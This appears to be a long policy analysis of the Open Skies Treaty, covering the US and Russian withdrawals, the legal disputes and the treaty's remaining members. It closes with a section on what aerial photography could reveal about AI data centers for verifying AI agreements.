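Satellites help explain that difference. Estonia needed the pictures much more than the United States did. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, argued that commercial satellite pictures could serve the treaty's purpose at lower risk. World Politics Review's *Trump's Withdrawal From the Open Skies Treaty Is Reckless and Self-Defeating* replied that the flights covered places satellites do not readily photograph. This mattered less to a country with many satellites.

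Satellites cannot be the whole explanation either, because in 1993 the Senate intelligence committee already expected the United States to learn little from the flights. Most likely, satellites and worse relations with Russia both contributed. The United States had never gained much intelligence from the flights that it could not get elsewhere, so it had less reason than its allies to tolerate the risk once Russia seemed more dangerous. Digital processing then gave American officials something specific to object to.

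### Where the theory fits poorly

Coe and Vaynman's model applies to agreements that limit weapons, but the Open Skies Treaty did not limit any. A Russian tank in an Open Skies photograph was therefore not evidence of cheating, and the treaty offered no reward that other members could withdraw if they saw too many tanks. For these reasons, the model does not show how much transparency was enough.

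The theory fits better if "arming" means preparing a surprise attack. Many scholars count measures against surprise attack as arms control, and the flights could reveal troops gathering at a border. But even if members had used every flight allowed over Russia and Belarus, they would have averaged only one every nine days and could have missed a fast build-up.

Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring never improves the observed party's position in a conflict, because a government would already have published anything that helped it. But a rival may not believe what a government publishes about itself. Canfil sees Open Skies as valuable mainly because a country with peaceful intentions could show them by letting others look. If so, being photographed partly benefits the observed country, and Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out that benefit.

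The model also includes only two countries, while the treaty had 34 members, so it leaves out what the United States gained when its allies learned something.

In the model, the observed party can also protect itself by closing its territory, which ends the military advantage the observer gained from monitoring. This assumption is reasonable for information that soon goes out of date, such as the position of a tank battalion, but power stations and ports don't move. By 2020 Russia had been photographing the United States for well over a decade, and it would keep those pictures even if the Americans left the treaty.

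## Why did the United States leave in 2020?

President Donald Trump had apparently decided to leave the Open Skies Treaty by October 2019, seven months before his administration announced the decision. Officials and their supporters mainly cited Russian violations, Russia's use of the pictures for targeting, satellites that they said made the flights unnecessary, and the price of new aircraft. Critics suspected that the people around Trump simply disliked arms control agreements. The violations were real, and the Biden administration later worried about them too, but they don't explain why the White House was in such a hurry to leave.

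### From a memorandum to the exit

On 7 October 2019 Eliot Engel, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to the White House that he had heard reports of a plan to leave the treaty. Two days later the Slate columnist Fred Kaplan reported that John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser until early September, had pushed for withdrawal, and that White House staff persuaded Trump to sign a memorandum of intent after Bolton left. The Omaha World-Herald reported that the memorandum ordered a withdrawal by 26 October. *U.S. Considers Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (Reif and Bugos, 2019) describes Kaplan's and the World-Herald's reports. According to RFE/RL's *Trump Signs Document Moving U.S. Closer To Leaving Open Skies Accord*, two officials also told the Wall Street Journal that Trump had signed such a document.

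The deadline passed without an announcement. On 30 October John Sullivan, the deputy secretary of state, told senators that the United States was still in the treaty and that its ambassadors to NATO and the OSCE wanted it to stay. He added that the administration had not yet consulted its allies or Congress, and that a decision to leave would need NATO's unanimous support. If the press reports were right, Trump had signed the memorandum before that consultation.

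The same day, Senators Ted Cruz and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution calling for withdrawal. It could not bind the president, but it contained most of the arguments the administration would make in May. Cruz and Cotton (2019), in *Calling for the withdrawal of the United States from the Open Skies*, cited Russia's violations, its digital cameras and its flights over Washington and New York. They added that American technology made the treaty's pictures largely unnecessary, and that membership cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

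In early 2020 the administration sent its allies a written questionnaire, and they said they wanted the United States to stay in the treaty. Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, announced the withdrawal on 21 May and gave formal notice the next day, which started the treaty's six-month notice period.

Pompeo said the United States might stay if Russia returned to full compliance, and Trump told reporters there was "a very good chance we'll make a new agreement". This offer is hard to take very seriously. When reporters asked Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state, what Russia would have to do, he called it "a fact pattern we'll have to deal with when we encounter it", according to *U.S. to Withdraw From Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2020). Some American complaints also concerned Crimea and the Georgian border, where Russia could hardly satisfy Washington without changing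 its position on who owned the land.

The exit took effect on 22 November 2020, less than three weeks after Trump lost the presidential election to Joe Biden.

### Would leaving do anything about the violations?

In a letter to Congress on 22 May, Pompeo and the defence secretary, Mark Esper, wrote that Russia had regularly violated the treaty since at least 2011, defeating its purpose of building confidence. They cited the Kaliningrad limit, the closed strip along the Georgian border and the refused flight over the Tsentr exercise. They also accused Russia of using the treaty for "expansionist propaganda", because it had offered other members a refuelling airfield in occupied Crimea.

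Most critics accepted that Russia was breaking the rules but doubted that leaving would help. Davis quotes Josep Borrell, the European Union's foreign policy chief, as saying that "withdrawing from a treaty is not the solution." Supporters of withdrawal replied that years of complaints hadn't worked either. According to The Daily Signal's *What US Leaving Open Skies Treaty Means for US-Russia Relations*, a firm response would strengthen the American position in later arms control talks because Russia would see that violations had consequences.

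Neither talks nor the threat to leave brought Russia into full compliance. Talks had removed the Russian restrictions over Chechnya and produced a promise about exercises, but they had not ended the Kaliningrad limit in six years. On the day the United States left, Pompeo wrote that Russia "remains in noncompliance".

Both sides also cited General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior officer. Cruz and Cotton quoted his 2017 testimony that the treaty should not continue "if the Russians aren't complying". Canfil cites testimony from the same year that, on balance, it would be best to keep the treaty despite the violations. Dunford seems to have wanted Russia to comply and the treaty to survive, but that doesn't settle what the United States should have done if Russia refused.

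Canfil is less reliable on the violations themselves. He writes that the State Department marked the dispute over Russian flight restrictions as resolved in 2018, but the department found Russia in violation in its report that year.

### The case from misuse

Tim Morrison, who had worked on Russia policy in Trump's National Security Council, made the fullest public case for leaving. In *Russia Flouts Another Treaty. So We're Leaving It*, he argues that the treaty was meant to build confidence but Russia was using it to collect military intelligence. Besides the warnings from American generals, he mentions a 2017 Russian flight that photographed the White House and Trump's summer retreat in Bedminster, New Jersey. After that flight, he writes, "the administration took notice."

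Canfil replies that nothing in the treaty forbids photographing a power station or a summer home. If the United States wanted such a rule, it could have raised the matter in the commission in Vienna or proposed an amendment, and it appears to have done neither. Russia could have blocked both, but an attempt would have put the complaint on record.

Peter Brookes of the Heritage Foundation, a more sympathetic critic, thought the United States had every right to leave. But in January 2020 he recommended staying for the time being, because the administration had "arguably yet to make an overwhelming public case". *Stay in the Open Skies Treaty…For Now* (Brookes, 2020) called for the intelligence agencies to assess the danger from Russian flights before anyone decided. When Ford faced questions about targeting four months later, he still could not explain the evidence in public.

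Leaving would stop Russian flights over the United States. Cotton argued that the country could then protect its most sensitive bases and still watch Russia's by other means. But Pompeo had also accused Russia of targeting Europe, and the withdrawal did nothing about that. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, pointed out that Russian aircraft could still photograph American bases in Europe, while American aircraft could no longer fly over Russia. Sixteen retired European commanders and defence ministers had made the same objection on 12 May. The objection is correct, although one of the sixteen, a former head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, had his own reasons to want the treaty to continue.

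By leaving, the United States would also lose its veto over new equipment. Members had so far certified only cameras, but Brookes mentions a worry that the remaining members might start using infrared and radar sensors over American forces in Europe.

### Were the flights obsolete?

In his office's *Cotton Statement on Withdrawal from Open Skies Treaty* (2020), Senator Tom Cotton called the treaty "as outdated and irrelevant as the VHS recorder or cassette deck." Morrison argues more carefully that commercial satellite pictures had become cheap, unclassified and easy to share, and that many allies could already see American satellite intelligence, so none of them needed expensive aircraft.

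Brookes disagreed about the price, arguing that old pictures from a company's archive might be affordable but that regularly ordering new pictures of a chosen place could cost smaller governments too much. He added that clouds often hide the Arctic, where Russia was building up its forces, and that an Open Skies flight might occasionally be the only way to photograph an important event quickly.

When the Senate approved the treaty in 1993, it already knew that American satellites were better than the flights. The only new part of the argument for leaving was therefore that the allies could now use commercial satellite images instead.

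Morrison also found it "telling" that the flights had not given warning of Russia's military adventures. This is a reasonable point against anyone who expected such warning, since Russia knew about each flight three days ahead. But his list of Russian misdeeds includes a chemical attack in Britain and an attempted computer hack, which aerial photographs could not have revealed in advance.

### The ageing aircraft

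The two OC-135B aircraft were old and needed replacing. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman who had commanded the unit that flew them, worried about what might happen when one broke down at a Russian airfield, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. He thought leaving the treaty was a mistake, though he also had a local interest because he represented the district that included the aircraft's base.

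Two new aircraft with digital cameras would cost about $250 million. Congress provided $41.5 million towards them for 2020, and the Air Force planned to ask for another $76 million for 2021. But at a Senate hearing on 4 March 2020, Esper told Cotton that he was "not prepared to recapitalize aircraft" until the administration had decided about the treaty, according to Military Times' *DOD won't offer contract for new Open Skies plane until treaty future* (2020).

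Cotton said in May that he was "particularly heartened" to save the money, which he wanted to spend on nuclear weapons. The saving was small by the Pentagon's standards. Spread over 25 years of flying, the new aircraft would have cost about $10 million a year to buy, and Brookes put the existing programme at just over $10 million. Cruz and Cotton's figure of "hundreds of millions" is therefore accurate only if it includes the new aircraft.

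Cost probably did not drive the decision. Congress had already approved the first payment, and Esper stopped it because he was waiting to hear whether the United States would stay in the treaty. But his freeze made staying less attractive, because each month of delay left American crews with older aircraft and worse cameras than Russia's.

The Air Force cancelled the replacement programme on 14 July (Sirota, 2020, *Air Force officially cancels Open Skies aircraft recap program*). In November a senior official told the Wall Street Journal that the government had "started liquidating the equipment". Two days after the exit, an Air Force official said that nobody had made a final decision about the aircraft (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal*).

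### What critics thought the real reason was

The Helsinki Commission (2020), a US government body that monitors security and human rights in Europe, published a statement in which its chairman, Representative Alcee Hastings, blamed the withdrawal on "ideological opposition to arms control agreements". Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center had earlier made a similar charge in *More Malfeasance on Open Skies*, published by Arms Control Wonk. He credited Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, with protecting the treaty and pressing the Air Force to modernize its aircraft. Mattis had since left, and Morrison, whom Bolton had promoted, was running Russia policy at the National Security Council.

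Some evidence supports this. Open Skies was the third arms control agreement that Trump left, after the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. When the United States left, his national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, praised him for "withdrawing us from outdated treaties". Cotton called the exit "another positive step". These remarks suggest that neither man saw the exit as a regrettable loss of a useful agreement.

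Still, these statements don't show that they would have left the treaty even if Russia had obeyed it. Morrison calls arms control "a powerful national security tool" and complains that its advocates treat it as an end in itself. American officers had also warned about the Russian flights before Trump took office.

Hostility towards Russia is easier to document, because supporters of the withdrawal openly gave it as a reason. Pompeo refused to stay just to maintain "an empty façade of cooperation with Moscow", according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), a survey in the American Journal of International Law. Morrison argued that President Vladimir Putin had shown no interest in openness, and cited Russia's 2012 decision to end a programme in which Americans helped secure its nuclear material. Opponents were often just as hostile to Putin. Engel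 and three other senior Democrats called the plan "yet another gift" to him.

The most likely explanation is that complaints about Russia had built up for years, and officials who wanted to leave the treaty gained influence after Mattis and then Dunford left office. The approaching election then gave them a deadline.

### What the allies said

Twelve European foreign ministries issued a joint statement on 22 May regretting the American decision. They said they shared Washington's concerns about Russia, and they promised to keep carrying out the treaty, which they called "functioning and useful". The German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement of the Foreign Ministries of Belgium, Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany* (2020) lists the signatories as Belgium, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. Early reports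 counted ten or eleven because some joined late.

Britain, Poland and the three Baltic states did not sign, but this did not mean they supported the withdrawal. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said he and his British, French and Polish counterparts had repeatedly told Pompeo that the violations did not justify leaving. A British official had defended the treaty before Parliament the previous October. In its own statement, Poland came closer to the American view, saying that efforts to make Russia comply had failed. No ally announced that it would leave too.

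The Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* promised to "explore options" for giving allies additional imagery to fill any gaps left by the withdrawal. Pompeo and Esper told Congress that talks with allies had begun to lay the groundwork for this. The offer was sensible, but it implied that the withdrawal might leave gaps, which weakens Morrison's claim that commercial satellites had made the flights unnecessary. Relying on this imagery would also make the allies dependent on what Washington chose to release, whereas under the treaty they could plan flights themselves.

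### Did Trump break the law?

The treaty lets any member leave on six months' notice, and the United States gave it. The legal dispute was about American law.

In 2019 the House of Representatives tried to ban the Pentagon from spending money on a withdrawal unless the administration met certain conditions. The Justice Department objected, and Congress settled for a weaker rule in Section 1234 of that year's defence act. It required the secretaries of state and defence to tell Congress, at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal, that leaving served national security and that they had consulted the other treaty members. Trump signed the act on 20 December 2019 but said he would follow such rules only where they were feasible and consistent with his constitutional powers.

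Pompeo and Esper's letter of 22 May contained both assurances. They simply did not wait the 120 days, which made a large difference:

| Step | What happened | With the 120-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Congress | 22 May 2020 | 22 May 2020 |
| Notice to other members | 22 May 2020 | 19 September 2020 |
| Exit | 22 November 2020 | 19 March 2021 |
| President on the day of exit | Trump | Biden |

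The administration could have obeyed the law and still left during Trump's term if it had written to Congress by about 21 March, but by May it was too late to do both.

The Justice Department's lawyers defended the decision in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). They argued that Congress cannot delay the use of a treaty's exit clause, because using it involves speaking for the country abroad and carrying out its treaties, which only the president can do. They relied heavily on a 2015 Supreme Court case, *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, about a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their place of birth in their passports. The court struck down the law because only the president can decide which foreign governments to recognize.

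The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) doubts that this case applies so broadly. In the same decision, the court rejected the government's claim to exclusive authority over all diplomacy. The passport law also required the president to contradict himself, whereas Section 1234 only imposed a delay. No court had ever held that Congress has no power over leaving a treaty, though the Justice Department could reply that Congress had never kept a treaty in force against a president's wishes.

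David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University who had worked at the Pentagon, set out three open questions just after the exit, in a guest post that Krepon (2020) published as *U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*:

- **Could the president leave against the wishes of Congress?** The nearest precedent was *Goldwater v. Carter* in 1979, when a group of legislators challenged President Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. The Supreme Court dismissed the case without settling the question. The justice with the decisive vote thought it premature because Congress as a whole had not acted. In 2019 it had, so Koplow thought the outcome of a new case hard to predict.
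- **Could the other members ignore the exit?** Peter Jones, a former Canadian negotiator of the treaty, proposed that they pause it one minute before midnight on 21 November. Biden could then cancel the withdrawal after taking office in January. Diplomats reportedly discussed the idea in Vienna, but nothing came of it.
- **Could Biden rejoin without a new Senate vote?** The usual view is that he would need two-thirds of the Senate again. The law professor Jean Galbraith argues that the Senate's original consent, given in 1993, remains valid after a president withdraws, so a later president could rejoin alone.

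Koplow's first question was the strongest challenge to the withdrawal, but judges might have refused to hear a lawsuit, or decided that Section 1234 did not forbid an early notice. Engel and a colleague wrote that Trump "deliberately broke the law", and Congress repeated in its next defence act that the withdrawal had not complied with Section 1234. In 2023 Congress went further and barred presidents from leaving NATO without its approval or the Senate's. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* describes that law as in tension with the 2020 opinion.

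### Why Biden did not go back

As a candidate, Biden called the withdrawal "short-sighted", but he never promised to reverse it. According to the Congressional Research Service, his administration had reportedly told allies by April 2021 that rejoining while Russia continued its violations could "send the wrong message to Russia" and weaken the American position on arms control more broadly. In May American officials told Moscow that the United States would not return (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*, Associated Press).

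Biden's decision not to rejoin makes it harder to dismiss Russia's violations as Trump's pretext, because Biden supported arms control and had just extended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It does not show that he would have left the treaty himself, because rejoining was harder than staying. Staying would have required only patience with Russia and money for new aircraft. Rejoining meant arguing with the Senate and appearing to make a concession to Putin. By April 2021 the Air Force had also taken its two Open Skies aircraft out of service, and it had no replacements on order.

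## Why did Russia follow, and what was lost?

Russian officials argued that the American exit had made the treaty one-sided. Russian aircraft could no longer photograph the United States, but America's allies could still photograph Russia and might pass the pictures to Washington. The treaty did not explicitly forbid such sharing, so the complaint had some basis. But the Americans would probably have learned little from the pictures, and by withdrawing to keep them from Washington, Russia gave up its own flights over Europe and Canada, which made up most of its total.

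The European states without reconnaissance satellites lost the most. Satellite images still showed Russian forces gathering around Ukraine in 2021 and 2022, and Open Skies flights would probably not have changed how governments responded. The treaty's 32 remaining members still carry out flights, mostly over one another.

### Russia's first reactions

Russia did not rush to leave the treaty. In December 2019, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia would not simply mirror an American withdrawal, according to Riddle, an online journal about Russia. After Pompeo announced the US withdrawal in May 2020, Mikhail Ulyanov, by then Russia's envoy to international organizations in Vienna, blamed an American "allergy" to binding arms control treaties. He called the decision regrettable and predicted less transparency and more mistrust. His statement, quoted in the European Leadership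 Network's *ELN brief on the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, did not mention sharing pictures.

On 23 May Ryabkov warned of political and legal problems if the allies shared pictures with Washington, and predicted that they would "probably find ways" to do it. But in the same interview he said he saw no problems for Russian security after the American withdrawal, according to TASS's *Open Skies Treaty data sharing with US would cause problems*. Perhaps he wanted to seem unimpressed, but the remark makes it harder to believe that such sharing was a grave danger. Three days later the Foreign Ministry said Washington should not "harbor too much hope" of keeping its access to the data, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions*.

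On the day the United States left, Leonid Slutsky, who chaired the Duma's international affairs committee, called the situation a "lopsided game" (Ren (2020), in *Flight data sharing with US worries Russians*). Russia reassigned its American flights to Europe for 2021, so it would still fly about as often as before, but flights over Germany could not show it a missile base in North Dakota. If the allies shared their pictures, the United States would keep most of its view of Russia without accepting any Russian flights.

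### The demand for guarantees

In July 2020 Ryabkov said that Russia would need "solid guarantees" from America's allies. At the treaty's review conference that October he told them they would face "a conflict of obligations", presumably between the treaty and NATO (Reif and Bugos (2020), in *Russia Highlights Unresolved Open Skies Issues*). In November the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, accused Washington of pressing its allies to hand over the pictures and to refuse Russian flights over American bases in Europe. Russia wanted each member to make a legally binding promise to do neither.

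The treaty already gave Russia the right to fly over American bases in European member states. A base in Germany, for example, is on German territory, all of which Germany must open to observation flights. In *The Skies are Closing In*, Graef mentions an allegation that Poland once refused part of a flight over the American missile defence site at Redzikowo. Russia was able to fly the route later, but Graef thinks the incident helped the treaty's critics in Moscow.

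The rules on sharing were less complete. Under the treaty, members may use the pictures only for its purposes. Under a 2002 decision by the Open Skies Consultative Commission, the pictures are also "sensitive information" that members must keep secure. Graef points out that neither text explicitly forbids giving them to a non-member. The treaty's purposes include openness and managing crises, so an ally could have argued that showing Washington a photograph of troops near a border served them.

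Such a ban would have been hard to enforce, because a member can copy a digital file without leaving a trace that Russia could inspect. The Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021) argues that written assurances would not have prevented leaks or restored trust, and that the pictures would add little to what American satellites already showed. American officials had similarly argued for leaving on the grounds that the flights were nearly worthless to the United States. If that was true, Russia had little to fear from a leak.

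Still, the allies would have given up little by accepting a ban on sharing the pictures if they really had no intention of sharing them, and a ban would have been more embarrassing to break than an ambiguous rule. The Carnegie Endowment faults the Europeans and Canada for not taking Russia's concerns seriously and for waiting, perhaps in the hope that Biden would rejoin the treaty.

In November 2020 Russia submitted a draft to the commission that would have added an explicit ban to the 2002 decision. The other members doubted that it was necessary but agreed to discuss it, and scheduled the next meeting for 25 January 2021. Just before Christmas, the Russian Foreign Ministry told them in a note that Russia would begin to withdraw unless they accepted the draft and Russia's other demands in a legally binding form by 1 January.

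Russia had asked for a change that the members might well have accepted, but it made accepting very hard for them. Sixteen foreign ministers, including those of Germany and France, replied on 30 December that the note had surprised them. They rejected its conditions but offered to hold an extraordinary session of the commission. Other governments sent similar answers, and some did not reply.

### From the announcement to the exit

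On 15 January 2021 the Foreign Ministry announced that Russia was starting its domestic procedures for leaving the treaty. The announcement came five days before Biden took office and ten days before the commission was due to discuss the Russian draft. Russia signalled that it would stay if the United States came back. A US return would have resolved the dispute over sharing the pictures, because Washington would again have had a right to them.

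After the Americans ruled this out in May, Russian lawmakers approved the withdrawal bill, and President Vladimir Putin signed it on 7 June, nine days before meeting Biden in Geneva, as Isachenkov reported. Later that month Russia announced that it would leave on 18 December.

The treaty's members held a video conference on 20 July about the consequences of Russia's withdrawal. NATO had called on Russia to return to full compliance, but Ryabkov rejected this and said that the Americans had destroyed the treaty's "balance of interests, rights, and obligations." *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reports that he told the delegates, "The train has left." France and Britain expressed disappointment and promised to stay in the treaty.

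Russia's decision is difficult to explain by intelligence alone. Russia had bought a modern long-range aircraft for these flights, the Tu-214ON, had been the first member to use digital cameras, and still used almost all of its quota. Had it stayed, it could have kept photographing European ports and American bases in Europe. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Moscow cared more about equal political status with the United States, and also welcomed a chance to play up differences within NATO. Graef argues that the treaty's opponents in the Russian leadership, who apparently included Putin, put the contest with the United States ahead of building confidence with Europe. These explanations fit the evidence better than the fear of a leak.

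No public evidence links Russia's withdrawal to a wish to hide its preparations for invading Ukraine, although it gathered troops near the border in the spring of 2021, between the announcement and the law. Russia had also offered to stay if the Americans returned, and it had to accept flights until 18 December. By then, newspapers had been reporting on its second build-up for weeks.

### What the other members lost

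Treaty members had made more than 1,500 observation flights since 2002, and the Carnegie Endowment estimates that almost a third of them went over Russia and Belarus. After Russia left the treaty in December 2021, the remaining members no longer had the right to fly over its territory.

The loss was greater for countries without reconnaissance satellites, such as Estonia and Portugal, than it had been for the United States. Their officers had been able to choose a Russian base and photograph it from an aircraft, without waiting for an ally to share satellite pictures. Ukraine's foreign ministry had called aerial monitoring and the exchange of information with partners "an important source" for assessing the military situation, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine to continue to participate in Treaty on Open Skies*. Small countries could still buy satellite pictures or ask Washington for them,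 but they had lost a source they controlled.

They also lost the regular meetings with Russian officers that the flights brought. Reif and Bugos quote Graef saying no amount of satellite reconnaissance could replace such contacts. The effect of the meetings is hard to measure, since years of them did not prevent the annexation of Crimea or the disputes over Kaliningrad.

Russia's exit also affected flights outside Russia. The treaty requires observation flights to stay at least ten kilometres from a non-member's border, so crews flying over Finland or the Baltic states can no longer go right up to the Russian border.

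Germany was especially unlucky. It had not had its own observation aircraft since a crash in 1997, and in 2017 it bought an Airbus A319 as a replacement. According to SWP, Germany planned to have the aircraft ready by mid-2021, which was around when Russia gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

### Would flights have given better warning in 2022?

Governments and the public had plenty of evidence of the Russian build-up without Open Skies. Commercial satellite companies published pictures of Russian camps and vehicles near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and again from that autumn. People living along the railways posted videos of trains carrying tanks. The American government released much of its intelligence. On 18 February 2022, six days before the invasion, the American ambassador to the OSCE estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine.

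Western governments disagreed mainly about what Putin would do with these forces. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that the French services had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. They already knew about the tanks, so seeing more of them in photographs with a resolution of 30 centimetres would have done little to resolve the disagreement.

One can only guess what flights might have added. The best case for them is probably 15 February, when the Russian defence ministry announced that some units were returning to their bases and Western governments replied that they saw no sign of a real withdrawal. An Open Skies crew, with Russian officers on board, could have photographed the bases. Under the treaty's timetable, a country that gave notice that day could have taken off on 19 February at the earliest. That would have left a few days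 before the invasion to show the pictures to governments that distrusted American intelligence, as many had since the Iraq war.

But Russia would probably have restricted such a flight, as it did over the Tsentr exercise in 2019. A refusal would have been suspicious, but Russia had for years refused or restricted flights even when it was not preparing an invasion. Russia could also have used a completed flight to support its denials, as it did with the 2014 flights.

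The treaty still covered Belarus, which let Russian troops attack towards Kyiv from its territory. But when its treaty partner Russia withdrew, Belarus had no observation aircraft, trained staff or facilities for the flights.

Flights would probably have given some smaller countries firmer evidence of their own and made Russian denials a little more awkward, but there is no good reason to think they would have stopped the invasion.

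### The treaty with 32 members

The OSCE lists 32 members of the treaty, including Ukraine, Georgia and Belarus. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in January 2021 that without Russia, members might start flying over their own allies, which would make the treaty symbolic. Members have since flown over their allies.

Germany took part in twelve observation and training flights in 2025, according to a government report published by the Bundestag. Spain, Portugal, Romania and the Benelux countries made at least one more that year, according to EMAD's *The Spanish Verification Unit Participates in an ‘Open Skies’ Observation Flight* (2025). The table combines the two sources, so it may leave out flights that involved neither Germany nor Spain.

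| Flown over | Flights in 2025 | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| Norway; the three Baltic states; Canada; the Czech Republic; Romania; France; Portugal and Spain | 7 | Germany |
| Germany and the Benelux countries | 1 | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 3 | Portugal, France and Britain |
| Georgia | 2 | Germany and Canada |

Eight of the thirteen flights were over NATO countries, which had previously agreed not to inspect one another this way. Such flights keep crews in practice, but Germany, for example, probably learns little from flying over Norway that Norway would not share on request. The flights over Georgia and Bosnia have a clearer purpose, because both countries are outside NATO and have unresolved conflicts.

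EMAD, the Spanish defence staff, lists three aircraft in service: the German A319 and a Romanian An-30, which have digital cameras, and a Turkish CN-235, which still uses film. On a Portuguese-led flight over Bosnia in July 2025, the An-30 covered 711.5 kilometres and took 600 pictures, mainly of military sites. Every participating country received a copy of the pictures. Germany lends its A319 to other members, so a country does not need its own aircraft to take part.

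The commission is less active than the OSCE page suggests. The page refers to monthly plenary meetings, but the German report lists meetings only in April, July and October 2025.

In October 2025 the members held their fifth review conference in Vienna, chaired by Bosnia, but could not agree on a final document. The eight Nordic and Baltic members blamed "a single State Party – Belarus" in their closing statement, *OSCC Review Conference* (2025), from the Permanent Mission of Iceland in Vienna. They immediately went on to call Russia's aggression against Ukraine indisputable, which suggests that the draft mentioned the war and Belarus would not accept this. The eight countries said they still valued the treaty and looked forward to carrying it out fully once the aggression had ended.

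Belarus also had complaints. Vasily Pavlov, a Belarusian diplomat, told the conference that his country had asked Germany and Romania about hiring an observation aircraft, but they had refused to discuss it because of the political and military situation. He added that Belarus could hardly use its right to fly over NATO countries while they kept their airspace closed to it, the state news agency BelTA (2025) reported. This objection is fair, although the treaty does not oblige anyone to rent Belarus an aircraft.

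Pavlov also said that the American and Russian exits had reduced the treaty's area by 80%, but the reduction was roughly 60%. The two countries cover about 27 million square kilometres, and the remaining members about 18 million. The figure reaches 80% only without Canada and Greenland.

### Talk of a revival in November 2026

European governments may now want to restore some of what was lost. On 10 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that European diplomats were ready to discuss reviving ways of preventing military conflict with Russia, including the Open Skies Treaty and limits on where countries may place certain missiles (Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026)). Valeria Shafirko (2026), writing for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, describes the treaty only as an example of the kind of arrangement the Europeans have in mind, so they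 might accept a new agreement similar to it.

The reported offer is a long way from a negotiation. Russia, Ukraine and the United States began talks in Abu Dhabi that same day, while the Europeans were still trying to get a seat. Four days earlier, the Kremlin had accused the Europeans of struggling to choose a representative, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Accuses Europe of Struggling to Decide Who Will Represent It* (2026). Meduza writes that the Trump administration was trying to persuade Moscow to include the Europeans, and that the diplomats themselves doubted the talks would bring a breakthrough. Encouragingly, a member of the Russian delegation told Reuters that ending the war was only one item on the agenda, as The Moscow Times also reported.

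Russia could rejoin the existing treaty only if the commission approved its application by consensus, so either Ukraine or Georgia could block it. Governments could avoid that veto by writing a new agreement. But unless the United States joined, Russia would face the arrangement it rejected in 2021, in which American allies could photograph Russia while American territory stayed closed to Russian aircraft.

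## What could rival states learn by observing each other's AI infrastructure?

An Open Skies crew flying over a large AI data center could tell that it exists, how big it is, roughly how much power it can use and probably which of its buildings are running. They could not tell which chips are inside or what they are doing. Proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements therefore rely mostly on inside access through measuring devices, chip tracking, inspectors and interviews with staff, though much of the equipment does not exist yet.

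AI infrastructure means the data centers, chips, power supply and networks used to train and run large AI models. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for Open Skies flights over it, so what such flights would show has to be inferred from the treaty's sensor limits and from studies of satellite pictures.

### A data center from above

The main buildings of a data center, the data halls, hold racks of computers. Machines outside bring in electricity and carry away heat. From the air, a data hall is a large, flat, pale roof that an analyst could mistake for a warehouse, but the equipment around it is more distinctive. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks data centers with commercial satellite pictures, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* lists cooling units, backup generators and substations as the features to look for.

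According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, most of this equipment is recognizable in images with 50-centimetre pixels, but recognizing the small fans on some cooling units requires pixels smaller than 30 centimetres. The treaty's 30-centimetre limit on ground resolution allows pixels of roughly 15 centimetres, which should be small enough to show everything in the table.

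| Part of the site | What a crew could photograph | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Data halls | The roof, or the foundations if the hall is unfinished | The size of the site, and perhaps the number of rows of racks |
| Cooling towers and chillers | Boxes with fans on top | Roughly how much power the computers can use |
| Substation | Transformers and steel frames, or in China often a plain building with cables coming out | How much power the grid can deliver |
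| Backup generators | Rows of long, thin boxes beside the halls | A check on the power estimate |
| Gas turbines | Round exhaust stacks | Whether the site makes its own electricity |

In 2025, photographs taken from an aircraft over the Memphis data center of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permission for only 15. After residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra ones. The Federation of American Scientists compared pictures of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. The builder said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but pictures from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

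### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment is a good guide to a site's power. Epoch AI uses this formula:

power for computers = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. A cooling unit's capacity depends on its type and the number and size of its fans. At a Google data center in Omaha, for example, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that together they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat, almost the same as the figure in a permit.

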